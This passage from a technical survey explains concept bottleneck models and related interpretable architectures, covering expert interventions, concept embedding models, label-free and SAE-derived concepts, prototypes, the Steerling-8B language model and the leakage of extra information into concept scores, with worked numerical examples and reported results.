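For knees, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network after training on about a quarter of the data. Knees are a favourable case because radiologists use these same signs to assign the severity grade, so the concepts contain most of the information needed to predict it. For birds, joint training reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the other two regimes reduced it by more than 6.

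*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger accuracy gap between the regimes on CUB. Species accuracy was 78.2% for the better of two joint models, 60.3% for independent training and 53.4% for sequential training. The independent and sequential encoders were also worse at predicting the concepts, so the gap doesn't come only from how g learned. The result suggests that the modest gap in the 2020 results depended on the network and its settings.

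A concept error as low as 3% for birds is weak evidence that the "red beak" unit responds to beaks. The majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, including labels for parts that the photograph doesn't show. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the original annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that reproduced those annotations perfectly would therefore have a concept error of about 18%, while one that recognised the species and looked up its typical attributes would have an error of zero.

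### Correcting a concept by hand

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept score with a value of their own, and g recomputes the answer without any retraining. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a living room in which the model wrongly detects a bed.

Suppose that the model gives "bed" a score of 0.8 and "sofa" a score of 0.6, and that g scores two possible rooms as follows:

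bedroom = 3 × bed − sofa

living room = 3 × sofa − bed

The bedroom score is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 and the living-room score is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, so the model answers "bedroom". If a person sees no bed and sets the bed score to 0, the bedroom score falls to −0.6, the living-room score rises to 1.8, and the answer changes to "living room". If g turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the probability of "living room" rises from 0.31 to 0.92.

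The same arithmetic helps to locate errors. The model predicts a bedroom whenever the bed score is higher than the sofa score. If the answer is wrong because the encoder detected a bed that isn't there, correcting the bed score fixes it. If the picture shows a living room with a sofa bed, both concepts may be correctly scored at 1, and the two rooms tie at 2. The fault is then in g or in the list of concepts, and no accurate correction to the scores will help.

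An intervention changes a concept's score inside the model, so it does not show what would happen if the concept changed in the world, for example if someone carried a bed into the room. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which may be good evidence of arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong "swelling" score can still improve the prediction.

They simulated a perfect expert by taking corrections from the datasets' own labels. For knees, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the severity error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, as expected from the example with weights 3 and 5. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error, because training had put so little weight on the concepts that the scores no longer meant the same thing as the expert's values. Corrections also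 helped less when g was linear than when it was a small neural network, which is a drawback because a linear g is the easiest to read. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference.

For birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together. Someone who can see that a wing is red also knows that it isn't black, so one correction sets every wing colour. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after corrections to several such groups. In the sequential and joint models, g takes raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so a true label of 1 has no obvious equivalent. The researchers therefore used the 95th percentile of each concept's scores in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". A joint model that passed probabilities to g responded better to corrections, but its species error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used raw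 scores.

These figures probably overstate performance in real use, because the simulated expert never misjudges a wing colour and the corrections for birds assume that all members of a species look alike.

### Which concept to correct first

Experts have limited time, so the order in which they correct concepts matters. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) develops several ways of choosing which concepts to correct. A simple one starts with the concept whose score is nearest 0.5, where the encoder is least certain. Another estimates how much each correction would change the probability of the current answer, averaged over the two values the expert might give.

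In the room example, both rules select the sofa. One selects it because its score of 0.6 is closer to 0.5 than the bed's 0.8, and the other because checking it has the larger expected effect on the answer. The probability of "bedroom", currently 0.69, would fall to 0.31 if the expert confirmed a sofa and rise to 0.96 if there were none. Weighted by the encoder's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average change is 0.34. The average for the bed is only 0.23, because the encoder already gives the bed a probability of 0.8. Yet the bed is the mistake, and correcting it would have moved the answer further towards "living room". Rules of this kind are designed to find large changes, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that they don't guarantee a change towards the correct answer.

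### Concept embedding models

A single number per concept leaves little room for other information, so a strict bottleneck loses accuracy if the list of concepts lacks something the task needs. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) therefore represents each concept by a vector, typically of 16 numbers.

For every image, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors per concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". A scoring function reads both vectors and estimates the probability p̂ that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

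ĉ = p̂c⁺ + (1 − p̂)c⁻

Suppose the vectors for "red beak" have two entries each, with c⁺ = (2, 0) and c⁻ = (0, 1). At p̂ = 0.1, the mixture is (0.2, 0.9). If a person sees that the beak is red and sets p̂ to 1, the mixture becomes (2, 0). An ordinary CBM is the special case in which c⁺ is always the number 1 and c⁻ is always 0. In a CEM, both vectors depend on the image, so "red beak" can have different vectors for a cardinal and a tern.

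Training combines the joint loss with random interventions, a procedure called RandInt. At each step, each concept's estimated probability has a 25% chance of being replaced by the true label. If this happens to the red-beak concept for a bird that has a red beak, the label predictor receives only c⁺ for that concept, so the species loss adjusts c⁺ but not c⁻. RandInt therefore trains the network to use corrected concepts, which ordinary joint training does not do. In the 2022 experiments, corrections helped CEMs trained with RandInt more than those trained without it.

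The advantage of CEMs is clearest when concepts are missing. The 2023 comparison included a version of CUB with only a quarter of the concept groups.

| Model | Species accuracy, all concept groups | Species accuracy, a quarter of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| Joint CBM, raw scores | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| Independent CBM | 60.3% | 44.8% |
| Sequential CBM | 53.4% | 40.0% |

A CEM loses only 3.5 points of accuracy when three-quarters of the named information is removed, so much of its answer must come from information the remaining names don't cover. Saralajew and colleagues confirm that a CEM's concept probabilities alone can't reproduce its predictions. This is a form of leakage, which means that a concept's representation contains information that its true label doesn't.

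CEMs' response to mistaken corrections fits this reading. They kept most of their accuracy after a few wrong interventions, whereas ordinary CBMs deteriorated quickly. The 2022 paper presents this as a reason to trust CEMs when experts may make mistakes, and suggests that even the wrong vector carries information about the species. But if a model's answer barely changes when someone tells it that a red beak is black, that person has less control over the answer.

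Extra capacity works less well when it isn't tied to concepts. Hybrid CBMs keep one number per concept and add a shared block of unlabelled numbers. They matched CEMs in accuracy before any concepts were corrected, but corrections had little effect because g could use the unlabelled block instead.

The 2023 paper goes beyond random interventions by training the model to use corrections well. Its intervention-aware version, IntCEM, learns a rule for choosing which concepts to correct alongside the rest of the network. During training it simulates a sequence of T corrections and weights the species loss after the sequence 1.1ᵀ times as heavily as the loss before it. This penalizes errors more heavily if they remain after many corrections; after six, the factor is 1.77. On CUB, species accuracy rose by about 10 points when experts corrected a random quarter of the concepts. Without corrections,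 the best IntCEM reached 78.0%, slightly below the CEM's 79.0%. The training also made the model more responsive to deliberately misleading corrections, and its concept vectors leaked more than those of CEMs or CBMs.

### Concept whitening

Training can also align a layer with concepts without forcing all information through them. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) does this by replacing batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each unit to have mean 0 and variance 1. The replacement also removes the correlations between units, which is called whitening, and aligns the layer's axes with chosen concepts.

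Like independence, whitening leaves the axes free to rotate, so example images of each concept are needed to choose their directions. Suppose a whitened layer contains u = (r + h)/√2 and v = (h − r)/√2. Photographs of red beaks that aren't hooked push the activations in the direction (0.71, −0.71). Rotating the first axis to this direction makes it represent r, and the second axis, which has to stay perpendicular, can then represent h.

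Only a few axes need concepts. The concept examples can come from a separate set of images, so nobody has to label every training photograph with every concept. Chen, Bei and Rudin report that the method works in any layer without reducing accuracy, and they use it to follow how a concept develops from early to late layers.

However, the unlabelled axes also contribute to the answer, so the named axes may not explain it. *Concept Embedding Models* leaves concept whitening out of its comparisons because that method offers no clear way to intervene.

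Two uncorrelated axes also can't both track correlated concepts exactly. In the earlier example, hooked beaks and strong talons have a correlation of 0.8. If the axes follow the two properties equally well, each can reach a correlation of at most 0.89 with its own property. A CBM doesn't have this limit, because its concept scores can be as correlated as the labels are.

### Selecting a few concepts for each image

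Knab and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on CBMs, of which 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025. They sort the designs by four parts: how the model encodes the input, where its concepts come from and how it represents them, how it predicts the output, and how it is trained. Within the second part, they separate the choice of concepts and their meanings from how the model detects them in data. A model may have sensible concepts but detect them poorly, or the reverse. CBMs are now also used for text, where concepts such as "overpriced" explain the predicted sentiment of a restaurant review, and in image generators that turn a written description into concepts before drawing the picture.

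Many recent designs score concepts with a pretrained model such as CLIP, which makes lists of thousands of concepts practical. But thousands of scores are too many for a person to check for one photograph, and people prefer explanations with a few concepts. One solution is to make g sparse, so that each species depends on few concepts. Another is to select a small set of concepts for each image, so that two photographs of the same species can have different explanations if one shows the beak and the other the tail.

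Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, study selection for each image. Their models multiply every concept score by a gate z between 0 and 1, so that the score for a species is

Σ z_m w_m ĉ_m

where w_m is the weight of concept m for that species. A concept with z_m = 0 has no effect on the answer. A small trained layer computes the gates from the image. After training, a threshold decides which gates count as open, and the researchers then retrain the weights using only the open ones.

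They compare three ways of making the gates sparse:

- An L1 penalty pushes the gates down, but a gate computed with a sigmoid function never quite reaches zero, so the threshold has to finish the job.
- An approximate L0 penalty stretches each gate slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess. If the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, a gate of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then exactly 0, while a gate of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and still has a useful gradient.
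- A Bernoulli gate opens at random during training, with a probability that the network learns for each concept and image.

The gates are trained on the species loss and the sparsity penalty, neither of which rewards selecting concepts that are true of the image. A gate for "webbed feet" may open for a songbird because that concept's score helps separate two species. Panousis and Marcos call this "flexibility", meaning that a model can improve its accuracy by departing from what the concepts mean.

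Concept accuracy can be high even when a model detects none of the concepts present. If 12 of 112 concepts are present in a photograph, a model that marks all 112 absent is about 89% accurate. Panousis and Marcos instead measure precision, the share of selected concepts that are present. If a model selects five concepts and two are present, its precision is 40%. Their Clarity score combines precision with sparsity and task accuracy.

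In the experiments, high task accuracy often came with lower precision, and models of similar accuracy differed markedly in how well their selected concepts matched the image. A short explanation is therefore easier to read but no more likely to be true. In a user study, Clarity matched participants' trust more closely than the standard measures did. Computing Clarity requires labelled concepts, so it can't be used to check the models with the largest vocabularies on images without those labels.

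### A Pong agent that tracked its opponent

A bottleneck can reveal that a model relies on the wrong concepts, even when every concept score is correct. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse and colleagues built bottlenecks into agents, called SCoBots, that learn to play video games by trial and error. SCoBots use several bottlenecks in a row. They first extract the objects on the screen, then compute properties and relations such as the distance between two objects, and use those to choose an action. Delfosse and colleagues convert the last step into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. The agents performed competitively on every game tested.

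In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that this agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, although anyone watching a good agent would assume that it follows the ball. The strategy can win because the opponent moves its paddle to meet the ball, so the paddle's position indicates roughly where the ball is. Delfosse and colleagues add that the game draws the ball with a flicker, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

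To check the explanation, they made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept playing. This removes the input that the tree relies on but leaves the ball in view, so an agent that followed the ball could play as before. In the normal game, a designer can't tell from the score whether an agent is following the paddle or the ball. The bottleneck also lets the designer fix the problem directly, by removing the opponent's position from the available concepts and retraining the agent.

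## Learning concepts without hand-made labels

Few datasets come with concept labels, and adding them by hand is expensive. Some researchers therefore use other models to propose the concepts and label the images. Others train a network to explain its answers by comparing the input with stored examples, which don't need names.

### Asking a language model for the concepts

A label-free concept bottleneck model uses pretrained models in place of human annotators. For the bird classifier, a researcher would build one as follows:

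1. Ask a language model which visible features distinguish each species. For a northern cardinal it might list "red crest" and "black face". Merge the lists for all 200 species and remove duplicates.
2. Use CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, to score every training photograph for every phrase. CLIP turns the photograph and the phrase into vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when they point in similar directions.
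3. Train a concept layer to predict these scores from the photograph.
4. Train a sparse linear layer to predict the species from the concept scores.

A related design called LaBo skips step 3 and passes CLIP's scores directly to the last layer, so it has to run CLIP on every new image. Another, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector called Grounding DINO for step 2. The detector draws a box around each concept it finds, which helps researchers discard doubtful detections.

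This procedure can produce concepts that are not visible in a photograph. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for pictures of skin lesions. CLIP still gives such phrases a score, and the last layer can use that score if it improves predictions.

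### How well automatic labels match expert ones

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave these methods the concept lists that came with three expert-labelled datasets, so that the choice of concepts couldn't affect the comparison. They first checked the automatic labels against the expert ones. In the table, the first figure is precision, the share of a model's "present" labels that the experts agree with. The second is recall, the share of the experts' "present" labels that the model matched. LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions about images.

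| Labelling model | 3D Shapes | CelebA faces | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The models can surely use the words for simple colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that they do badly on 3D Shapes because its computer-generated pictures look unlike their training images. Larger or newer models might do better. But someone with a new dataset and no expert labels can't tell whether the models will perform on it as they did on CUB or as they did on 3D Shapes.

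Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on the automatic labels. The task score below is F1, which combines precision and recall on the final labels. Concept accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a concept's score is higher for an image that shows the concept than for one that doesn't.

| Dataset | Task score: expert labels | Task score: label-free | Concept AUC: expert labels | Concept AUC: label-free |
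|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| CelebA | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CUB | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The label-free model did the tasks about as well as the model with expert labels, but its concepts were far less accurate. Random scores should give an AUC of 0.5, so a value of 0.25 is hard to interpret on its own, and the gap between the two models is more informative. On CUB, VLG-CBM had much better concepts than the label-free model, with an AUC of 0.79, but a lower task score of 0.60, so choosing between them by task accuracy would select the model with worse concepts.

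The original papers on these methods reported higher accuracy on CUB, but they used up to ten thousand generated concepts instead of the 112 expert ones. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list passes more information to the last layer even if the concept names are meaningless. De Santis and colleagues tested an extreme case by giving VLG-CBM random words as concepts. The model came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two of these words per prediction.

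This happened because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in photographs of those species. If a random word can be marked as present only in photographs of cardinals, learning to detect that word is almost the same as learning to detect cardinals. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector check every photograph for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real words.

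### Discovering concepts first and naming them afterwards

A language model writes its list without knowing what the image encoder can detect. One alternative is to start from the features an encoder has already learned, extract them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and name them afterwards. De Santis and colleagues call their version M-CBM and build it in these steps:

1. They train an SAE on the activations of a finished image classifier and remove latents that almost never fire.
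2. For each remaining latent, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second group are similar to the first, to force a precise description. GPT-4.1 proposes a name, which can't be the name of a class.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, half of which activate the latent.
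4. They train a new concept layer on these labels, on top of the frozen encoder, and then a sparse linear layer that predicts the class.

De Santis and colleagues train a new unit for each concept on images labelled with the concept's name. Using the SAE latents themselves as the bottleneck would be simpler, but a latent's name is only a hypothesis about what it responds to. Training on the labelled images ties the new unit to the name, even if the original latent responded to something slightly different. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 concepts they used on CUB.

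They count how many concepts each prediction uses so that models can be compared fairly. A concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight, ignoring the sign. The count is the smallest number of concepts that make up at least 95% of the total contribution, averaged over images and classes. If five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10 and the threshold is 9.5. The top three add up to 9 and the top four to 9.6, so the count is 4.

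With an average of five concepts per prediction, M-CBM was 73.7% accurate on CUB, compared with 76.7% for the opaque classifier it started from and 58.1% for a label-free CBM. On ImageNet the figures were 72.2%, 76.2% and 62.2%. M-CBM's real concepts gave better accuracy than random words with three to five concepts per prediction, but the difference largely disappeared with ten or more, so its accuracy is evidence for the concepts only when each prediction uses few of them.

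Its concept layer also agreed well with GPT-4.1's labels for new images, with an AUC of 0.90 on CUB. However, GPT-4.1 also wrote the training labels, so the layer may have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes. For one type of mole, some of the concepts concerned skin tone. De Santis and colleagues think artefacts from the highlighting probably misled GPT-4.1.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also use an SAE to find concepts, but they compute the scores differently. One model describes the images that most activate each latent. A second model turns the descriptions into short phrases naming candidate concepts and rates them, with instructions to give lower ratings to any that aren't visible or that describe the background. An algorithm then chooses the set of phrases whose CLIP vectors best reconstruct the image vectors. The method expresses each image vector as a weighted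 sum of a few phrase vectors, discards the remainder, and uses the weights as concept scores.

Over 11 datasets, this model averaged 86.97% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original CLIP vectors. It also matched CLIP almost exactly when classifying images without training on the task, at 69.73% against 69.69%. The rebuilt vectors therefore keep nearly all the information needed to tell the classes apart. However, a sum of phrase vectors can be close to an image vector even if some of the phrases are false. For a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, the concept with the largest contribution was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", although the breed has no stripes. Still, the 39 volunteers in a user study rated these explanations above those built from a language model's list.

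### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

SAEs often have thousands of latents, too many to check by hand. In *AnyBottle* (October 2026), Stammer, Rao and colleagues choose a small subset by comparing the bottleneck with an opaque "teacher", a small neural network trained on the same frozen encoder. They add concepts one at a time:

1. Fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs and compute the residual, the part of the outputs they don't explain.
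2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that matter to the teacher but not yet to the bottleneck.
3. List the SAE latents that are active in those regions, and add the one whose activations best match the residual.
4. Retrain the bottleneck, and stop when it is close enough to the teacher or no longer improves.

Suppose the residual for "golf ball" is 0, 2 and 0 on three images. A latent with activations of 0, 1 and 0 scores 2 on their measure, while one with an activation of 1 on every image scores 2/√3, or about 1.15. The first scores higher because it is active only where the bottleneck leaves a residual. In one run, this procedure added a latent for toothed chains that improved recognition of chainsaws, and later added one for small spheres that helped with golf balls.

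The final classifier learns to work with any number of concepts, taken in the order the method found them. At each training step, the method picks a random cut-off and sets every concept after it to zero. For a new image, the classifier can then add concepts one by one and stop once it is confident enough.

The table compares the two methods. For De Santis and colleagues, the third column is the average number of concepts that make up 95% of the contribution. For Stammer and colleagues, it is the maximum number available, and their accuracy is averaged over classes. Each method has its own opaque baseline, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

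| Method and dataset | Concepts in the bottleneck | Concepts per prediction | Accuracy minus opaque baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Santis and colleagues, CUB | 278 | 5 | −3.0 points |
| De Santis and colleagues, skin lesions | 73 | 5 | −6.6 points |
| De Santis and colleagues, ImageNet | 2,648 | 5 | −4.0 points |
| Stammer and colleagues, ten ImageNet classes | 34 | up to 34 | +0.3 points |
| Stammer and colleagues, 102 kinds of flower | 166 | up to 166 | +1.1 points |
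| Stammer and colleagues, skin lesions | 447 | up to 447 | −2.2 points |

Easy images need far fewer concepts than the maximum. Stammer and colleagues illustrate this with individual images. The classifier passed 90% confidence after two concepts for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. The method also worked on text, using 94 concepts to sort news articles by topic with almost no loss of accuracy.

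A person could check the names of all 34 concepts in the bottleneck, but Stammer and colleagues used an automated agent to name them and left human verification to future work. The method also copies the teacher's faults when it matches the teacher closely. If the teacher recognises a disease from a ruler in the photograph, the method will look for a latent that detects rulers. AI agents wrote code for the method and the baselines, and the researchers say they didn't systematically test all of it, so bugs could affect the accuracy figures.

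### Prototypes instead of names

A network can also explain an answer by pointing to a similar example from its training data. For instance, it can match part of a bird in a new image to part of a bird in a training image. Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known network of this kind, in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It needs species labels but no concept labels.

ProtoPNet's encoder divides a photograph into a grid of patches and outputs a vector z for each. The network also learns a fixed number of prototypes for each species, such as ten, and each prototype p is a vector of the same length as z. It measures the squared distance d between each prototype and every patch, and converts the smallest distance into a similarity:

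s = log[(d + 1)/(d + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a distance of 10 scores 0.10. A linear layer then computes the species from the similarities.

The training loss is

L = L_task + λ₁L_cluster + λ₂L_separation

L_cluster is the distance from an image's closest patch to the nearest prototype of its own species, averaged over images. Reducing it makes some patch in each photograph of a cardinal more similar to a cardinal prototype. L_separation is the negative of the same average, but measured to the nearest prototype of any other species, so reducing it pushes the patches of a cardinal away from the prototypes of terns.

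These terms leave each prototype as an abstract vector that might not match any real image. At intervals during training, ProtoPNet therefore replaces every prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of its species. This step, called projection, lets a person look at a prototype, because the prototype is now exactly the encoder's output for a real patch. Finally, training adjusts the last layer with an L1 penalty on the weights that connect each prototype to species other than its own. This penalty discourages reasoning such as "it is a tern because it doesn't look like a cardinal".

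Accuracy on cropped CUB photographs was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same encoders with an ordinary last layer. But projection only shows where a prototype came from, not which of its properties affect the similarity score. If a prototype shows a cardinal's head, the score could depend on the red color, the crest or the blurred leaves behind it. User tests of prototypes are important because the loss doesn't require the encoder's similarity scores to match human judgments.

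### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a more general design in 2018, in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. The output for a class is

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x)

Each hᵢ is a learned basis concept, and θᵢ is its relevance to the answer. An autoencoder with a sparsity penalty learns the concepts, and a second network computes the relevances. As with an SAE, people name the concepts afterwards.

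Unlike the weights of a linear model, the relevances depend on the input. Without a further constraint, the network could keep a concept fixed at 1 and do all the work in θ, and the "explanation" would then be an ordinary opaque network. The loss therefore includes the penalty

‖∇f(x) − Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x)‖

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. With a single concept, the product rule gives ∇f = θ∇h + h∇θ, so the penalty equals the size of h∇θ. It is zero when the relevance stays constant under small changes to the input. Near any one image, the network then behaves like a linear model of its concepts, although its weights can be quite different for a very different image. The penalty does nothing to make the concepts themselves easy to name.

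### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies several of these ideas to a language model with 8 billion parameters. It combines automatically labelled concepts with unnamed ones and connects both linearly to the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' technical report from June 2026, describes the method. The model generates text by filling in masked tokens, one block at a time.

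To produce named concepts automatically, Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of short tags from documents, grouped them into 33,732 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label passages with them. A language model gave the labels on new passages an average score of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a check on 100 concepts, nine people saw only the words most strongly associated with each one. They considered the words a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and incoherent in 17%. Many of the labels are therefore meaningful, but the model also learns from noisy ones.

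Just before the output, the network has a hidden state h for each token, a list of numbers from which it predicts the word. Steerling-8B splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is the sum of the known concepts, each a learned vector Kᵢ multiplied by a score between 0 and 1. The second part, u, is a similar sum over a much larger set of discovered concepts that have no names in advance, and ε is the remainder.

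Four losses train the model together:

- The language loss rewards correct predictions of the masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the known concepts' scores with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
- The reconstruction loss trains u to match what is left of h after subtracting the known concepts that the labels say are present.
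- The independence loss penalises covariance between k and u, to discourage the discovered concepts from duplicating the named ones.

Two further measures encourage the model to use its concepts. Training randomly drops the remainder, so the model can't depend on it. Training also replaces the predicted scores with the true labels, always at first and less often later, which makes it harder for the scores to carry hidden information.

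The last layer is linear. If W is the vector for a possible next word, that word's score before conversion to a probability, its logit, is

k·W + u·W + ε·W

We can therefore calculate each concept's contribution exactly. If "investing" has a score of 0.8 and its vector's product with W is 2.5, it adds 2 to the logit, and removing it with everything else fixed lowers the logit by 2. But because ε is defined as the remainder, the sum would be just as exact if random vectors replaced the concepts. The split is informative only if the named concepts account for much of the output.

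### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Guide Labs trained models using amounts of computation that spanned three orders of magnitude. It claims that the models became easier to interpret as they grew, and that the concept module reduced performance by only a small, fixed amount. It also reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs sells the model and made these measurements itself, so they need independent confirmation.

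The claim about interpretability rests on four measures. Training directly reduces two of them, the concept loss and the independence loss, so it isn't surprising that a larger network reduces them further. The third is the share of the output that comes from concepts instead of the remainder, counting named and discovered concepts together. If named concepts contribute 1 to a logit, discovered concepts 8 and the remainder 1, the share is 90%, even though named concepts account for only 10%.

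For the fourth measure, a language model rates how well the words that a concept's vector promotes fit the concept's name. A better match means that switching the concept on affects the output in roughly the way its name suggests. This measure is the most interesting because no loss targets it directly, although training probably encourages a good match indirectly. Whenever the true labels replace the predicted scores, the vector for "investing" is active in passages about investing, so the language loss falls if the vector promotes words that are common there. The measure also doesn't test whether the concept's score is high on the right passages.

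### The objection to training on interpretability signals

Accurate concept scores are weaker evidence that a network uses those concepts if it was trained to produce the scores. The concept loss rewards scores that match the labels and the language loss rewards correct words, but a network can do well on both without using the scores to choose the words. Steerling-8B could score "investing" correctly in every financial text but use its discovered concepts to predict the word "diversify", and the concept scores alone would not reveal this.

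The linear path deals with this version of the objection quite well. If a concept has no effect on the output, its contribution is close to zero, and anyone can compute that number. An ordinary classifier fitted to a network's activations doesn't provide this check, because it may detect information that the network never uses. In an example from Guide Labs, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The named concept that contributes most to the answer is "Risk and Danger", at 0.017. That is small whether 0.017 is a change in a logit or a share of the total, so no single named concept explains much of this answer.

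But the linear path covers only the last step. Dozens of opaque layers produce h before the model computes any concept scores, and h may already largely determine the next word. Suppose those layers make "diversify" the likely next word because it often follows similar questions. The concept module could detect from h that the next word concerns investing, give "investing" a high score, and add to the logit for "diversify". The concept's contribution to the logit would be real and its size known exactly, but the choice of word would have caused the concept score. The same problem arises when a bird classifier identifies the species first and then predicts the attributes typical of that species.

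Steering is the most natural test of whether concepts cause the output, but Guide Labs' method doesn't isolate the linear path. Guide Labs promotes a concept by adding its vector to the hidden state at every layer from a chosen one onwards, so the effect also passes through opaque layers. It suppresses a concept by subtracting the vector in those layers and lowering the logits of the words the concept promotes. Setting only the concept's score to zero would be a cleaner test, though the discovered concepts and the remainder could still promote the same words.

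The linear path also doesn't solve leakage, where a concept carries information that its name doesn't describe. In an example from Guide Labs, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender, so the number for its contribution is correct, but its name only partly explains what it contributes. The company therefore limits its claim to specific questions about inputs, concepts and similar training data, and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

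The random-word test that De Santis and colleagues used on image classifiers could be adapted to check the named concepts. This would involve training a second copy of the model with the concept labels shuffled between passages, then comparing how much of the output the named concepts account for in each copy. If the shares were similar, a large share would not be evidence that the concepts' names are right.

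## Leakage of extra information into concept scores

Suppose that two equally common species both have black wings. A concept bottleneck model gives "black wings" a score of 0.90 for every photograph of one species and 0.99 for every photograph of the other. Both scores round to "present", so concept accuracy is perfect. The true concept carries 0 bits of information about the species, but the score carries 1 bit, enough to tell them apart every time. Even a linear label predictor g can use this information. With a weight of 100 and a threshold of 0.945, g converts the two scores to −4.5 and +4.5 and gives the correct species a probability of about 0.99.

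Joint training encourages this leakage. The concept loss averages 0.058 for these scores, compared with 0.010 if both were 0.99. This increase of 0.048 lets the species loss fall from 0.69, the lowest possible without the extra bit, to about 0.01, so the total loss is lower for any concept weight λ below about 14. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would raise the concept loss by only a tenth as much and still differ.

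The problem appears when an expert corrects the score by hand. Both species have black wings, so the expert sets the score to 1 for both. That is above the threshold, so the model now labels every photograph as the second species, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50% even though the correction was truthful.

Leakage takes two forms. Let C_i be the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i the network's representation of it, Y the task label and I the mutual information. Task leakage occurs when

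I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

and leakage between concepts occurs when

I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

If only one of the two species has a red beak, the "black wings" score also carries 1 bit about "red beak", while the true wing label carries none. Both inequalities compare totals, so they can miss a leak. If detection errors remove half a bit of information about the species from a score and leakage adds half a bit, the score shows no excess.

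### Predicting labels from irrelevant concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage occurs even without joint training, which early work had blamed. In joint training, the task loss can change the encoder. They instead trained an encoder on just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images of handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed, so both concepts were false for every image. They then trained a second network to predict from the two finished scores whether the digit was odd or even. It reached 69% accuracy, although the true concept labels would allow only 50%.

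It could do this because a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and that distance varies among images that are all clearly "no". The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Concepts defined by random boundaries also leaked, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts. A bottleneck's high task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task, as De Santis and colleagues later found with random words.

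Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a needed concept is missing. Their artificial task had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the correct answer was "yes" if at least two were true. The model had units for only two of the concepts. When those two agree, they settle the answer, but they disagree in half of cases, and then the answer depends on the third. The best possible AUC from the two true labels is therefore 0.875. A jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

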